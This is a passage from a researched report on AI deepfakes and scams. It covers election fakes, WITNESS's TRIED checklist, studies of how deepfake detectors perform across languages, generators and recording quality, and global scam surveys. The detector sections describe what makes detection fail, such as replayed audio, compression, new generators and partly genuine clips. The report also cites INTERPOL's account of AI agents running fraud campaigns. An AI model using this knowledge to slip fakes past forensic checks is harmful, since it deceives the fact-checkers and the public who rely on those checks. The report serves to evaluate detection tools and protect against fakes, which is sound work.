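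Sumon Rahman, a media scholar in Dhaka, told Abrar and Islam that such videos would "undoubtedly" affect voters, because people readily believe whatever suits their own side. If he is right about why, the videos mostly reached people who had already chosen a party, though they could still have increased turnout or hostility. He told the Daily Star that undecided voters were the main target, but that doesn't show the videos affected them.

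The same gap exists in the most famous case, from Slovakia. A fake recording released two days before the 2023 election seemed to capture an opposition leader and a journalist, Monika Tódová, discussing how to rig the vote. GIJN states that the recording helped swing the election. As evidence, it cites the release just before a legal ban on campaigning, and says that Tódová's friends told her about educated colleagues who believed the recording. This shows that the fake deceived people, but not how many of them voted differently.

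Officials in Bangladesh expect the problem to return at the coming local elections. On 3 December 2026 the chief election commissioner, Nasir Uddin, warned that people abroad were using AI to mislead the commission and the public, according to 24 Live Newspaper's *স্থানীয় নির্বাচনে এআই অপতথ্য নিয়ে সিইসির হুঁশিয়ারি*.

### The TRIED benchmark

WITNESS turned its experience into a checklist called TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. anlen and Wojciak based it on the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with the fact-checkers and experts involved. It groups its questions under six headings:

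- *Real-world conditions.* Did the developers test the tool on compressed, noisy and low-resolution files before releasing it?
- *Transparency.* Does the tool explain its result and state its limits, or only print a percentage or the word "fake"?
- *Access.* Can a fact-checker with basic technical skills afford it, and does it work without a stable connection?
- *Fairness.* Does it perform equally well across languages, accents and skin colours?
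- *Durability.* Do the developers update it, and will they withdraw it when they stop?
- *Fit with other checks.* Does it support a wider investigation, or present itself as the final answer?

An outsider can answer some of these questions in an afternoon. For example, anyone can upload a Khmer recording and see whether the tool warns that it doesn't support the language. A newsroom could use the list to choose between two subscriptions, and a regulator could turn parts of it into minimum requirements. The cases also show that each kind of failure happens, which a developer who tests only on clean English video might never discover.

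A newsroom can't use the list to find out how often a tool is wrong. A benchmark is usually a test that produces a score, but TRIED has no test files or pass mark, and two people could answer its fairness question differently about the same tool. Measuring error rates requires a large set of recordings whose origin is known, such as the one that Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS have since built, which the next section covers.

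The only figure WITNESS gave at the launch, in *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, is that 36% of the cases the Force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons including poor files and unrepresentative training data. But these were unusually difficult files that local journalists couldn't resolve, so the share for ordinary files is probably lower. WITNESS also has no comparison group of equally bad recordings from, say, Germany, so its cases can't show how much of the trouble comes from language or skin colour and how much from compression, which would affect German files too. The failures in Mexico and Ukraine suggest that file quality and access to good tools explain a lot of it.

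The TRIED report acknowledges that its aims can conflict. A developer who publishes exactly how a detector works helps forgers evade it, so anlen and Wojciak recommend disclosing only general information, such as what kinds of file the tool can handle. Making a detector free to everyone can also do harm, as the Mexican journalists discovered. In Myanmar, an online detector flagged a genuine video of a former chief minister of Yangon as fake. The Force reduces this risk by having experts interpret the results, but its dependence on a few dozen volunteers limits how many cases it can take.

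## How detection tools perform across languages and recording conditions

WITNESS's casework can't separate the effect of language from the effect of damaged files. Laboratory tests can come closer, because researchers can change one thing at a time.

### How a detector learns

Developers train a detection tool on thousands of files labelled genuine or fake. A typical speech detector has two parts. The front end is a large model, usually already trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech, that turns a few seconds of sound into a list of numbers. The back end is a smaller model that turns those numbers into a score. Training adjusts the detector until fakes score high and genuine recordings score low. The finished tool flags any file that scores above a set threshold.

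A detector learns to use whatever separates the fakes from the genuine files in its training set. Often this is a faint trace that a particular generator leaves in the sound or the pixels, and a new generator may leave a different one. A new language can cause errors because it has sounds and rhythms that the training examples lacked. Apps that compress files remove fine detail, including many of these traces, and add distortions to genuine files.

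### What the scores mean

A detector can flag a genuine file as fake (a false positive) or pass a fake as genuine (a false negative). Raising the threshold for flagging a file reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Researchers who test speech detectors therefore usually report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. At an equal error rate of 10%, the tool flags 10% of genuine recordings and misses 10% of fakes, compared with 50% of each for random guessing.

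Tests on images and video more often report the *AUC* (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine files wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%, so a higher AUC is better, unlike a higher equal error rate.

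Neither number shows how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how rare fakes are, as with hateful tweets. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 videos, of which 10 are fake, with a tool that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. The tool flags 9 of the fakes and 99 of the 990 genuine videos, so only 9 of the 108 flagged videos, or one in twelve, are fake. A newsroom that uses the same tool on 100 disputed videos, half of them fake, gets 45 correct flags and 5 wrong ones.

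For half of the platform's flags to be right, the tool would have to flag fewer than 1% of genuine videos. Detectors with excellent scores can miss most fakes at that level. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Fair Talking-Bench*, 2026) trained a detector called FTCN that reached an AUC of 99.54% on fakes from generators represented in its training data. When they set the threshold so that it flagged only one genuine video in 1,000, it caught 37% of the fakes.

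Researchers also set the threshold for an equal error rate using the correct answers, which users don't have. Users mostly rely on the threshold that comes with the tool. *CivicBench* (2026) tested detectors at their default thresholds on political footage from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. The published detectors wrongly flagged between 10.6% and 37.0% of the genuine clips. At the higher rate, the platform in the example would flag 366 genuine videos to catch its handful of fakes.

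Plain accuracy can be even more misleading. One detector that Wu and colleagues tested was right 88.5% of the time but had an AUC of 36%, which is worse than guessing. Their dataset has eight fakes for every genuine video, so a tool that labeled every video fake would be right 89% of the time.

### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

A detector can become much less accurate on fakes from a new generator, even when the language stays the same. For *SpeechFake*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) made more than 3 million fake recordings with 40 speech tools. They trained one detector only on recordings from text-to-speech programs, which read text aloud in a ready-made voice. Its equal error rate was 0.44% on new recordings from the same programs, 16.85% on cloned voices, and 25.66% on fakes from vocoders, which rebuild a recording from a compact description of its sound.

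In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) compared 96 detectors, built by combining four front ends, four back ends and six training sets. They trained each detector three times and tested it on 13 test sets. The front end and training set made a big difference, while the back end hardly mattered. Detectors trained on a standard 2019 collection had an error rate of 1.8% on that collection's own test. Those detectors had an error rate of 44.9%, not much better than guessing, on fakes made with neural audio codecs, a newer technique that compresses speech into a short code and rebuilds it.

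Video detectors also perform poorly on kinds of fakes they weren't trained on. Wu and colleagues made 23,712 fakes with eight recent "talking-head" generators, which animate a single photograph to match a recording. They tested 17 existing detectors, most of them trained on a 2019 collection of older face manipulations. Fifteen had an AUC below 72%, and the best reached 81%. When the researchers trained four detectors on the new fakes, all four scored above 99%.

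The detectors earned those high scores partly by learning what each group's faces looked like, because the fake videos showed different people from the genuine ones. When Wu and colleagues made fakes of the people in the genuine videos, the AUC of one detector fell from 99.98% to 46%, and the other three did little better. The scores stayed at 50% or lower when the researchers filmed 126 volunteers and made fakes of them. This matters for politicians and presenters because fakes of them circulate alongside genuine footage of them.

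Fakes are also harder to detect when part of the video is genuine. For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 consenting volunteers at home on their own webcams and made about 380,000 fake clips of them. SpeechForensics, a detector that looks for mismatches between lips and sound, had an AUC of 82% on fakes from the lip-syncing program LatentSync when the voice was also cloned, but 49% when the voice was real. Viewers mistook 27% of the LatentSync fakes with cloned voices for genuine, and 67% of those with real voices, although the second figure is based on only 30 clips.

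Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated on social media. Most came from the United States, and some were genuine items that somebody had called fake. The best detector from a university or government body had an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but every tool struggled, and simple edits could make them less accurate, especially on video. Training data covers American politicians speaking English about as well as anyone, so poor language coverage can't explain these scores. The collection is small, though, and most of the fakes date from 2023 and 2024.

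Detectors also struggle with more recent fakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that people had used as evidence for claims about news events, and 638 genuine photographs. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. Detectors often make the same mistake, so if several of them agree on a picture, running it through them all, as the Mexican journalists did with the El Chapo photograph, is less reassuring than it seems.

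### Is it the language?

People often say detectors fail in some countries because the local language has little training data. Huang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the effect of language by training detectors on English and Chinese, then testing them on 46 languages with the same speech generators throughout. They reported separate scores for nine languages and one pooled score for the other 37.

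A detector with no pretrained front end had an equal error rate of 0.6% in English, 9.7% in French and 20.3% in Hindi. The pooled rate for the 37 other languages was 4.9%, about half the rate for French, even though French is one of the best-documented languages in the world.

The researchers then added a front end pretrained on speech in many languages, and the error rate fell to 0.2% in English, 1.0% in Hindi and 0.2% for the pooled languages. These results took 50 passes through the training data. After 20 passes, the error rate was already 0.3% in English but still 11.9% in Hindi. A developer who tested only in English would have seen little reason to train past that point, and would have released a tool that got about one in eight Hindi recordings wrong.

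Users should expect worse performance than these results suggest, because the pooled score could hide terrible results in a few languages and the detectors had already been exposed to all of the generators.

Results for South-East Asia are worse. In *Bridging the SEA Gap*, Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026) made fakes by passing genuine recordings in Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Hindi and Tamil through neural audio codecs. A detector trained on English and Chinese codec fakes had an equal error rate of 6.76% on its own test set and 28.13% on the new one. The researchers attribute the increase to differences in sounds, tone and rhythm. Tone is a weak explanation, because Chinese is tonal and four of the six new languages aren't. The recordings also came from different sources, including YouTube videos and Malay conversations, so recording conditions may explain some of the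 increase.

El Kheir and colleagues compared detectors on fakes in 23 languages, and their results do not fit well with the idea that poorly resourced languages are the hardest. Among detectors trained on the 2019 collection, Swahili was difficult only for those using a front end called Wav2Vec2, which had an error rate of around 15%, compared with about 2% for two other front ends. Among detectors trained on codec fakes, German was the hardest language, with error rates of 29% to 36%, while Bulgarian, Estonian and Maltese were consistently easy. Irish had an error rate of about 6% with two front ends and 43% with another.

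The detectors may do well in smaller languages because the fakes are worse. El Kheir and colleagues suggest that the synthetic voices in Bulgarian, Estonian and Maltese still contain obvious traces of synthesis. If so, detection in those languages will get harder as the voices improve, and today's good scores are a poor guide to how well a tool will protect their speakers in a few years.

The two video studies don't support a simple ranking either. Wu and colleagues trained four detectors on fakes with English speech and tested them on fakes with Chinese and Spanish speech, using the same faces and generators. All four did worse on Chinese than on English, and worse still on Spanish. The strongest detector's AUC fell from 99.99% in English to 95.70% in Chinese and 87.97% in Spanish.

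In BabelFake, which covers English, German, Italian, French and Spanish, the hardest language depended on the detector. SpeechForensics did best on Spanish and worst on Italian. Another detector did best on Italian after training on one collection, and best on English after training on another. All five languages are European and have plenty of data, so BabelFake shows that detectors can perform unevenly across languages even when data is plentiful, but not how a shortage of data affects them.

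The claim is therefore too simple, but a lack of data probably still hurts detection. In these tests, the best remedy for an unfamiliar language is a multilingual front end, but it can help less if its own training included very little of that language. Developers also can't find problems in languages they never test.

None of these studies discusses results for Hausa, Bengali, Urdu or Amharic, which together have several hundred million speakers. Huang and colleagues pooled 37 languages, which may include some of these four, and Chetia Phukan and colleagues mention a separate 2026 benchmark of codec fakes in Indian languages, which may include scores for Bengali or Urdu. A tool's published error rate may not apply to the local recordings that a fact-checker in Kano or Dhaka needs to check.

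WITNESS also suspected that skin colour affected detection in its casework. SpeechForensics had an AUC of 81% on white volunteers in BabelFake and 75% on other volunteers, but most of the gaps that Segna and colleagues found were under four points. Wu and colleagues found the lowest accuracy for Black people with nearly all of the generators they used. However, FTCN, with its threshold set to avoid false alarms, caught 45% of the fakes of Black people and 33% of the fakes of white people. Some tools seem to perform worse on people with darker skin and others better, so buyers need to check the particular tool.

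### Phone lines, replayed audio and messaging apps

Damaged recordings are harder to check in every language. The hardest of El Kheir and colleagues' 13 test sets consists of fakes played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Average error rates on it were between 41.6% and 47.5%, depending on the front end, so the detectors were close to useless on these recordings. The leaked Bolivian conversation that reached WITNESS had been re-recorded in the same way.

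Telephone distortion reduced accuracy less. On a test set that includes it, the average error rate was 14.2% with the best choice of training data. That is still far too high for a detector's result to settle a dispute on its own, because the detector would label roughly one genuine phone call in seven as fake.

Messaging apps and social networks recompress what people send. *TrueFake* (2025), a collection of AI-made images that includes versions shared on social networks, cites earlier findings that this processing significantly lowers detectors' accuracy by hiding the features they rely on. The problem is common in Lin and colleagues' collection, where about 87% of the images were at 480p or 720p and most of the videos were below 720p. The speech studies don't compare the same clip before and after it goes through an app such as WhatsApp, so they don't measure how much that step affects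 detection.

The table compares equal error rates before and after a change in conditions. The rows from Huang and colleagues are the most useful because little changes in them except the language or the type of generator.

| What changed | Study | Detector | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, from English to Hindi | Huang and colleagues | No pretrained front end | 0.6% | 20.3% |
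| Language, from English to Hindi | Huang and colleagues | Multilingual front end | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Generator, from text-to-speech to cloned voices | Huang and colleagues | No pretrained front end | 0.4% | 16.9% |
| Generator, from text-to-speech to cloned voices | Huang and colleagues | Multilingual front end | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| Language and recordings together | Chetia Phukan and colleagues | Trained on English and Chinese | 6.8% | 28.1% |
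| Recording, from web clips to replayed fakes | El Kheir and colleagues | Average with Wav2Vec2 | 17.4% | 41.6% |

With a weak detector, a new language and a new type of generator raise the error rate by similar amounts. A multilingual front end removes nearly all of the added error from a new language but leaves most of the added error from a new generator. The replay row doesn't isolate the effect of replaying the audio, because the two test sets also contain different fakes, but the error rate is so high that replaying probably accounts for much of it.

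Detectors also differ in how sensitive they are to sound quality. El Kheir and colleagues measured how evenly each one performed on clean and poor recordings, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. Among detectors trained on codec fakes, one with a front end called EAT scored 0.10, and a similar one with Wav2Vec2 scored 0.26. Their overall error rates were close. A newsroom that receives mostly poor recordings might prefer EAT, but EAT was also the front end with the 43% error rate in Irish.

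### The Microsoft, Northwestern and WITNESS dataset

A shared set of test files would let buyers compare tools under the same conditions. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues released one with more than 50,000 files, described in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025). They think a few examples from each of many generators are more useful for testing than millions from a few generators.

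The audio part starts with 10,000 fake clips, 250 from each of 40 speech generators. The team then made three damaged versions of every clip by adding electronic noise, adding background sounds such as street noise, or stretching it in time. The visual part has 250 images from each of 43 generators, ten silent videos from each of 27 systems, and 250 images that the team altered to fool detectors.

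WITNESS contributed real cases from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, labelled "likely manipulated", "likely authentic" or, where the experts reached no conclusion, "inconsistent".

Roca and colleagues published no detector scores, so their dataset doesn't yet show which tools work. The scripts for its audio clips come from an English collection, and none of its three kinds of damage simulates a phone line, a replayed recording or a messaging app. Apart from the WITNESS cases, everything in the dataset is fake. A tool that called every file fake would get a perfect score on the generated part, so testers have to add genuine recordings of their own to measure false positives.

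Another difficulty is that the files are free to download, so a company could train its detector on them, although this is banned, and then score well. Roca and colleagues therefore advise anyone buying a commercial detector not to use the dataset to choose one.

### What helps, and what it costs

Local training data made detection more accurate in South-East Asia. When Chetia Phukan and colleagues added recordings in the six languages to the English and Chinese ones, the error rate of the same type of detector fell from 28.13% to 15.74% on the local speech, and rose slightly on English and Chinese, from 6.76% to 8.16%. GARUDA, a small model they designed for the purpose, had an error rate of 2.78% on the local speech and 3.17% on fakes from codecs that were not in its training data. With a quarter of the training data, its error rate was 8.29%, so a language with few recordings can still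 get a useful tool.

Larger models cost more to run. GARUDA took 1.21 seconds per clip, while a much larger model trained by the same team took 12.32. At those speeds, a service checking a million voice messages a day, one at a time on each processor, would need about 14 processors for GARUDA and about 143 for the larger model.

Asking a general-purpose audio model whether a clip is fake costs even less, but it worked badly. Five such models, none trained for the task, labelled 4% to 8% of the South-East Asian clips correctly. Most of the clips were fake, so the models probably called nearly everything real. These models are older and smaller than the best available now.

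Training detectors on varied fakes is as useful as training them on varied languages. Huang and colleagues trained a detector on the 2019 collection, and it had an error rate of 45% on English clips of public figures from the internet. The same design trained on fakes from 30 tools had an error rate of 7.5%. Developers have to keep adding new fakes because new generators come out all the time, and making them can take a lot of computing. The fakes for Fair Talking-Bench took 25,000 hours of graphics processor time.

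A less resource-intensive approach is to train detectors without relying on the artifacts of any one generator. SBI, the best of the 17 existing detectors that Wu and colleagues tested, was trained on imitation fakes that its developers made by blending each face image with itself. It had about 4% as many parameters as the largest detector tested, which had an AUC of 60%.

Fact-checkers can adjust a detector's threshold to suit their own recordings without any fakes or training. A Hausa radio station, for example, could run 300 of its genuine recordings through a detector, including phone interviews and voice messages from listeners. If the tool flags 60 of them, its standard threshold is wrong for that station. Raising the threshold until it flags only three would make a flag much stronger evidence of a fake. The resulting false positive rate of 1% would be a rough estimate because it rests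 on only three recordings. The station would also miss more fakes, and it couldn't know how many without a collection of Hausa fakes to test.

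## Do the harms concentrate where protection is thinnest?

The evidence from the cases so far is mixed. For each case, the table lists which protection was weak, what harm followed, and whether a better-protected place fared better.

| Case | Weak protection | Harm | Did a better protected place do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets, 2022 | Few moderators for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese | Most hateful tweets stayed up | Not measurably, since most stayed up in English and German too |
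| Scam tweets, 2022 | Enforcement in India, Kenya and Nigeria | 72% of scam tweets stayed up | Yes, 10% stayed up in a small American sample |
| Adverts barred from Taiwan | No identity check in other countries | Meta's software showed the adverts there instead | Yes, partly at other countries' expense |
| Deepfake adverts in Nigeria and Ghana | No penalty for the platform, and advertisers out of police reach | Lost deposits, total unknown | Unclear, since similar adverts ran in Poland and Canada |
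| Sexual deepfakes in South Asia | Unread reports and unsympathetic police | Images stayed up, and relatives killed some of the women | Sometimes, but reports went unread in Scotland too |
| Grok's undressing images | xAI's own safeguards, everywhere | Millions of sexualised images | Unknown, because nobody counted where the women lived |
| Political recordings | Detection tools and access to experts | Politicians dismissed real speeches, and some clips stayed unresolved | Not tested |

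Journalists and campaigners noticed most of these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often the harm happens in different countries. Comparing countries requires data collected the same way in many of them, and scams are the harm with the most data of this kind.

### Losses per victim and losses per economy

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that works with banks, police and technology companies, surveys adults around the world about scams every year. Its *Global State of Scams* (2025), produced jointly with Feedzai, a company that sells anti-fraud software to banks, covers 46,000 adults in 42 markets.

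Scams took a much larger share of GDP in Nigeria (11.3%), Kenya (10.9%) and Pakistan (2.5%) than in the United States (0.2%). The average loss per victim was higher in richer countries, at $2,885 in Austria, $2,132 in Singapore and $1,087 in the United States, compared with $140 in Pakistan and $130 in South Africa.

Both rankings can be right, because a country's total depends on how many people lose money as well as how much each of them loses:

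*loss per adult = share of adults who lost money × average loss per victim*

In the United States, 22% of adults lost an average of $1,087, or about $243 per adult. In Pakistan, 39% lost an average of $140, or about $54 per adult. The average American adult lost more than four times as much, but American output per person is more than 50 times Pakistan's. Relative to output, Pakistan's losses were about 12 times as large.

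The GDP figures still don't show that thin protection caused the harm. If scammers took $100 from one in a thousand adults in every country, poor countries would lose a bigger share of GDP even if protection were identical. The share of adults who lose money is a better test because it doesn't depend directly on how rich the victims are. In the 2025 survey, it was 41% in Africa and South America, 24% in North America, 20% in Europe and 19% in Asia.

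Some countries don't fit the pattern. Indonesia and Türkiye lost about 0.1% of GDP, much like Ireland and Taiwan, although X published no moderator counts for either country's main language. Belgium, a wealthy country covered by EU law, was in the top ten at 0.7%. Sweden had one of the lowest average losses per victim, at $153, so wealth doesn't reliably predict large losses either.

Most of the scams in the survey probably never went through content moderation, since people most often said that scammers had reached them by phone call (53%), text message (51%) or email (47%). The figures are therefore a better test of policing and banking than of how well platforms moderate posts and adverts. They also don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

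On banking, the survey does show a gap. About one in five African and South American victims recovered at least some of their money, compared with 35% in Europe and 44% in Oceania. Scams also seem to be more stressful for poorer victims. In Africa, 83% of people who had experienced a scam found it stressful, compared with 66% in Europe.

### A new way of counting victims

The figures for losses as a share of GDP change too much from year to year to be reliable. According to the alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024), Pakistan lost 4.2% of GDP in 2024, Kenya 3.6% and South Africa 3.4%. A year later Kenya's share had tripled, Pakistan's had fallen by two-fifths, and South Africa had dropped out of the top ten, so its share was below about 0.7%. Scammers can't have changed their habits that much in a year. The average American loss also fell from $3,520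 to $1,087.

Much of the change came from how the alliance handled its data. In 2025 it hired a new research agency, set quotas for age, gender and region, and removed the top 2% of reported losses, or up to 5% in countries with many extreme answers. This is a reasonable way to exclude errors such as an extra zero, but it also means the alliance removed a larger share of reports in some countries than in others before comparing them.

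The Global Anti-Scam Alliance also changed its survey questions in 2026, as its *Measuring What Matters* describes. The survey now asks people whether they have encountered a scam in the past 12 months, then shows them a list of common types to help them recall a particular incident. Those who interacted with a scammer are asked whether they lost money, including money stolen later using information they had shared.

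People who lost money choose a range, such as a band of a few hundred dollars, and then give an exact amount. Anyone whose answer falls in the top half of the previous year's losses has to confirm or correct it at both stages. The alliance then deletes contradictory answers. It also deletes losses bigger than a year's household income, unless the person describes debts or other circumstances that explain them.

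These checks mostly catch answers that are too high. People who report small losses don't get the same chance to correct them upwards, so the results tend to be conservative. The income rule also applies at much lower sums in Pakistan than in Austria, and may remove some genuine losses in Pakistan.

The alliance uses France to show how it reaches a national total. Of 2,410 French respondents, 129 had lost money, or 5.4%. Applied to the adult population, that gives about 2.9 million victims. They lost an average of €1,573, and the alliance puts the total at €4.65 billion. (Those two numbers actually multiply to €4.56 billion, so there is a small error somewhere.)

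The French estimate is imprecise because it rests on 129 victims. Sampling error alone puts the number of victims nationally anywhere between about 2.4 million and 3.4 million. The average loss is even less reliable. If one of the 129 had lost €50,000 more, the average would have risen by €388 and the national total by about €1.1 billion. In a country with 1,000 respondents instead of 2,410, one large loss would shift the average even more, so rankings of countries by average loss are untrustworthy unless the gaps are very large.

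The new method cut the number of victims sharply. The first column below comes from the 2025 report and the second from the alliance's 2026 surveys.

| Place | Lost money, 2025 survey | Lost money, 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 markets | 23% | 9% |
| United States | 22% | 9% |
| Asia | 19% | 9% |
| Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | 41% | 21% |
| Kenya | 53% | 36% |

The alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026), published in November, gives the worldwide figure, and its *State of Scams in Africa* (2026) gives the African one. The American and Kenyan figures for 2026 come from *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) and *State of Scams in Kenya* (2026), and they count people who lost data as well as money.

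The rates at which people lost money fell everywhere under the new survey method, but the gap between Africa and the rest of the world remained. Africans were 1.8 times as likely as the global average to lose money under the old method and 2.3 times as likely under the new one. Kenya's rate went from about 2.4 times the American rate to four times. This is the best evidence in the surveys that scams succeed more often where protection is thin, and it is stronger than the GDP shares because the gap persisted when the questions changed.

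An outside survey also suggests that the new method is more accurate, at least for the United States. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 6% of American adults had been victims in 2025, much closer to the alliance's new 9% than to its old 22%. Gallup's estimate of total losses, $68 billion, was close to the $64.8 billion in the 2025 report. The earlier survey may have overstated the number of American victims several times over and understated the average loss, so that the two errors roughly cancelled out, but nobody knows whether they also did in Nigeria.

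Victims in rich countries still lose more each. The average loss was $2,735 in Europe, according to the alliance's *Three in Four Europeans Hit by Scams* (2026). In Thailand it was 11,951 baht (about $336), and national losses totalled $1.85 billion, according to EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026). That total is about a third of one per cent of Thailand's GDP, while the French total is a little under a fifth of one per cent of France's. On these figures, middle-income Thailand loses roughly twice as large a share of its GDP as France, a much smaller gap than those in the 2025 ranking.

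### People who aren't on the panel

Even the improved surveys are unrepresentative in poorer countries. In 2025 the alliance recruited everyone through online panels, which are made up of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. Almost half of the 46,000 respondents had a university degree, and only 5% hadn't finished secondary school. The adult populations of Pakistan and Nigeria are far less educated, and quotas for age, gender and region don't correct for that.

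The bias probably exaggerates losses. Feedzai's report found that younger and better educated people were more likely to lose money, possibly because they spend more time and money online. The alliance then applied the panel's rate to all adults, including those who rarely use the internet. *Scams costing 33% more than $7b IMF loan* (Hussain, 2025) converted Pakistan's estimated loss of 2.5% of GDP into $9.3 billion. At $139 per victim, that would require about 67 million victims, more than a quarter of Pakistan's population, including children.

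A World Bank survey gives a much lower figure for Kenya than the alliance's 36%. According to Radio Generation's *Nearly half of Kenyans targeted by mobile phone scams*, 49% of Kenyan mobile phone owners had received a scam call or message in a year, and 2% had sent money. The survey covers only calls and texts, so it misses fake shops, adverts and messaging apps. But calls and texts are among the main routes for scams, and the other routes seem unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 36%. The true rate for ordinary Kenyans is probably between the two, and may be much closer to 2%.

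Large institutions sometimes repeat the higher figures, which can make those figures look better established than they are. The United Nations Development Programme's *Countering Digital Scams* (2026) reports that some countries lose 10 to 11% of their GDP to scams. That matches the alliance's 2025 results for Kenya and Nigeria, so it is probably the same estimate.

### What African police said about AI

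INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. The figure comes from its annual Africa assessment, which draws on a survey of 36 member countries there, so it reflects what police forces believe about the cases that reach them. (OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) gives the number of countries surveyed as 26.)

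Police often can't tell whether AI was involved. Either a chatbot or a person could have written a fluent scam message, and detection tools are unreliable on the poor recordings officers usually get. INTERPOL also describes these forces' readiness for AI as "alarmingly low", which is good reason to doubt that they can identify it. The word "enabling" is vague too, since it could cover both a cloned voice that fooled the victim and a translated sentence that made no difference.

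Estimates of AI's role in crime depend heavily on definitions, as an American example shows. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about 4% of its total estimate. That is a share of losses, while INTERPOL's figure is a share of crimes, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be strange if African criminals used AI so much more than those who target Americans. The 55% figure can't show that AI misuse concentrates in Africa unless somebody asks European and American police the same question.

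INTERPOL's loss figures are far lower than the alliance's. INTERPOL's total for cybercrime losses across Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million, or roughly 30 cents per person. The alliance's estimate of 10.9% of GDP would put Kenya's losses alone at about $13 billion, 27 times INTERPOL's figure for the whole continent. Police records leave out victims who never complained, while the survey probably includes many people who lost little or nothing.

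### Where scams are made

The country where a scammer works and the country where the victim lives can have quite different levels of protection. A gang needs to work where police won't raid it, but its victims can be anywhere, as long as they have a phone and some savings.

Many large gangs run scam centres, which are offices or guarded compounds where workers contact strangers all day. INTERPOL (2026) reported in March that such centres, once confined to one region, now exist worldwide and involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to commit fraud. In INTERPOL's August report, 72% of the African countries surveyed said they had scam centres, with the most in southern and west Africa. Their leaders are hard to identify because they work through intermediaries and shell companies, and they often keep operating after police close a site.

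South-East Asia remains the centre of the scam industry. AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026) reports a UN estimate that scam gangs took at least US$88 billion (S$113 billion) from people in Asia-Pacific in 2025. Most of the syndicates are of Chinese origin, and they exploit corrupt officials and use AI. The Daily Star's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to $114 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the same report's upper estimate, US$114.1 billion, and says losses had at least tripled since 2023. This total covers victims in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand. Several of those countries are rich and well policed, so weak law enforcement in one part of the region can lead to losses in another.

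INTERPOL describes several uses of AI in this kind of fraud:

- Gangs use AI-generated content and written scripts to add sextortion to romance and investment scams. Sextortion means threatening to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay.
- Criminals in Africa use AI to write convincing emails to companies in Europe and North America, posing as a colleague or supplier who needs a payment.
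- Fraudsters combine real personal data with invented details to create people who don't exist. They have used these identities to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards, and some get past biometric checks.
- AI agents can plan and carry out a whole fraud campaign, from choosing targets to demanding the ransom.

The invented identities make policing harder, because bank accounts and SIM cards are often the only traceable link in a scam run from abroad. The account names that DUBAWA found behind the Abena Mensah scam would be of little use to police if AI had made up the four men.

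INTERPOL also says that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. Better-organised gangs may have adopted AI first, in which case some of the difference would be due to their organisation rather than to AI.

Trafficked workers make the harm harder to map. A compound in a weakly policed country that steals only from Americans would add nothing to that country's scam losses. But the people locked inside are victims too, and surveys that ask adults at home how much money they lost will miss them. This harm is linked fairly directly to thin protection, since gangs need places where nobody will free their workers. The suspected trafficking victims police found in the October raid near Accra are one example.

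### Children and sexual images

Surveys of sexual deepfakes are much rarer than surveys of scams. UNICEF said in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that their images had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In some of those countries, it was one child in 25. The numbers come from a study with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups that work against the sexual exploitation of children.

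Surveying children is much better than counting police reports, since many children would never tell an officer. Surveys still miss children who don't know that a fake exists or won't admit it to an interviewer. One in 25 is a very high rate, and it shows that the problem isn't limited to celebrities or to the countries whose newspapers cover it most.

But the headline figures don't compare these 11 countries with a group that has stronger laws and more moderators. A nudify app works on a school photograph from any country, so rates in Europe or the United States might be just as high. Protection probably matters more after someone has made the image, when it determines how long the picture stays up and whether the police help, but UNICEF's totals don't measure either.

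INTERPOL's August report also cites about 600,000 sextortion detections by the security company TrendAI. These are probably messages its software caught, so the total depends partly on how many people use the software, and one victim could receive several.

### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore is the clearest exception to the idea that scams concentrate where protection is weak. It has strict laws, attentive police and advertiser verification, yet its victims had the fifth-highest average loss in the 2025 survey. That average is probably based on fewer than 200 victims, so the exact ranking means little, but scams on Meta's platforms have plainly been a serious problem for Singapore's police.

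The European Union is the other important exception. On 3 December 2026 its regulators preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect people from scam adverts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says millions of deceptive adverts on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. It also says Meta hadn't properly assessed tactics such as adverts in which AI-made or altered public figures seemed to have profited from an investment. Nigerian journalists found the same kind of adverts.

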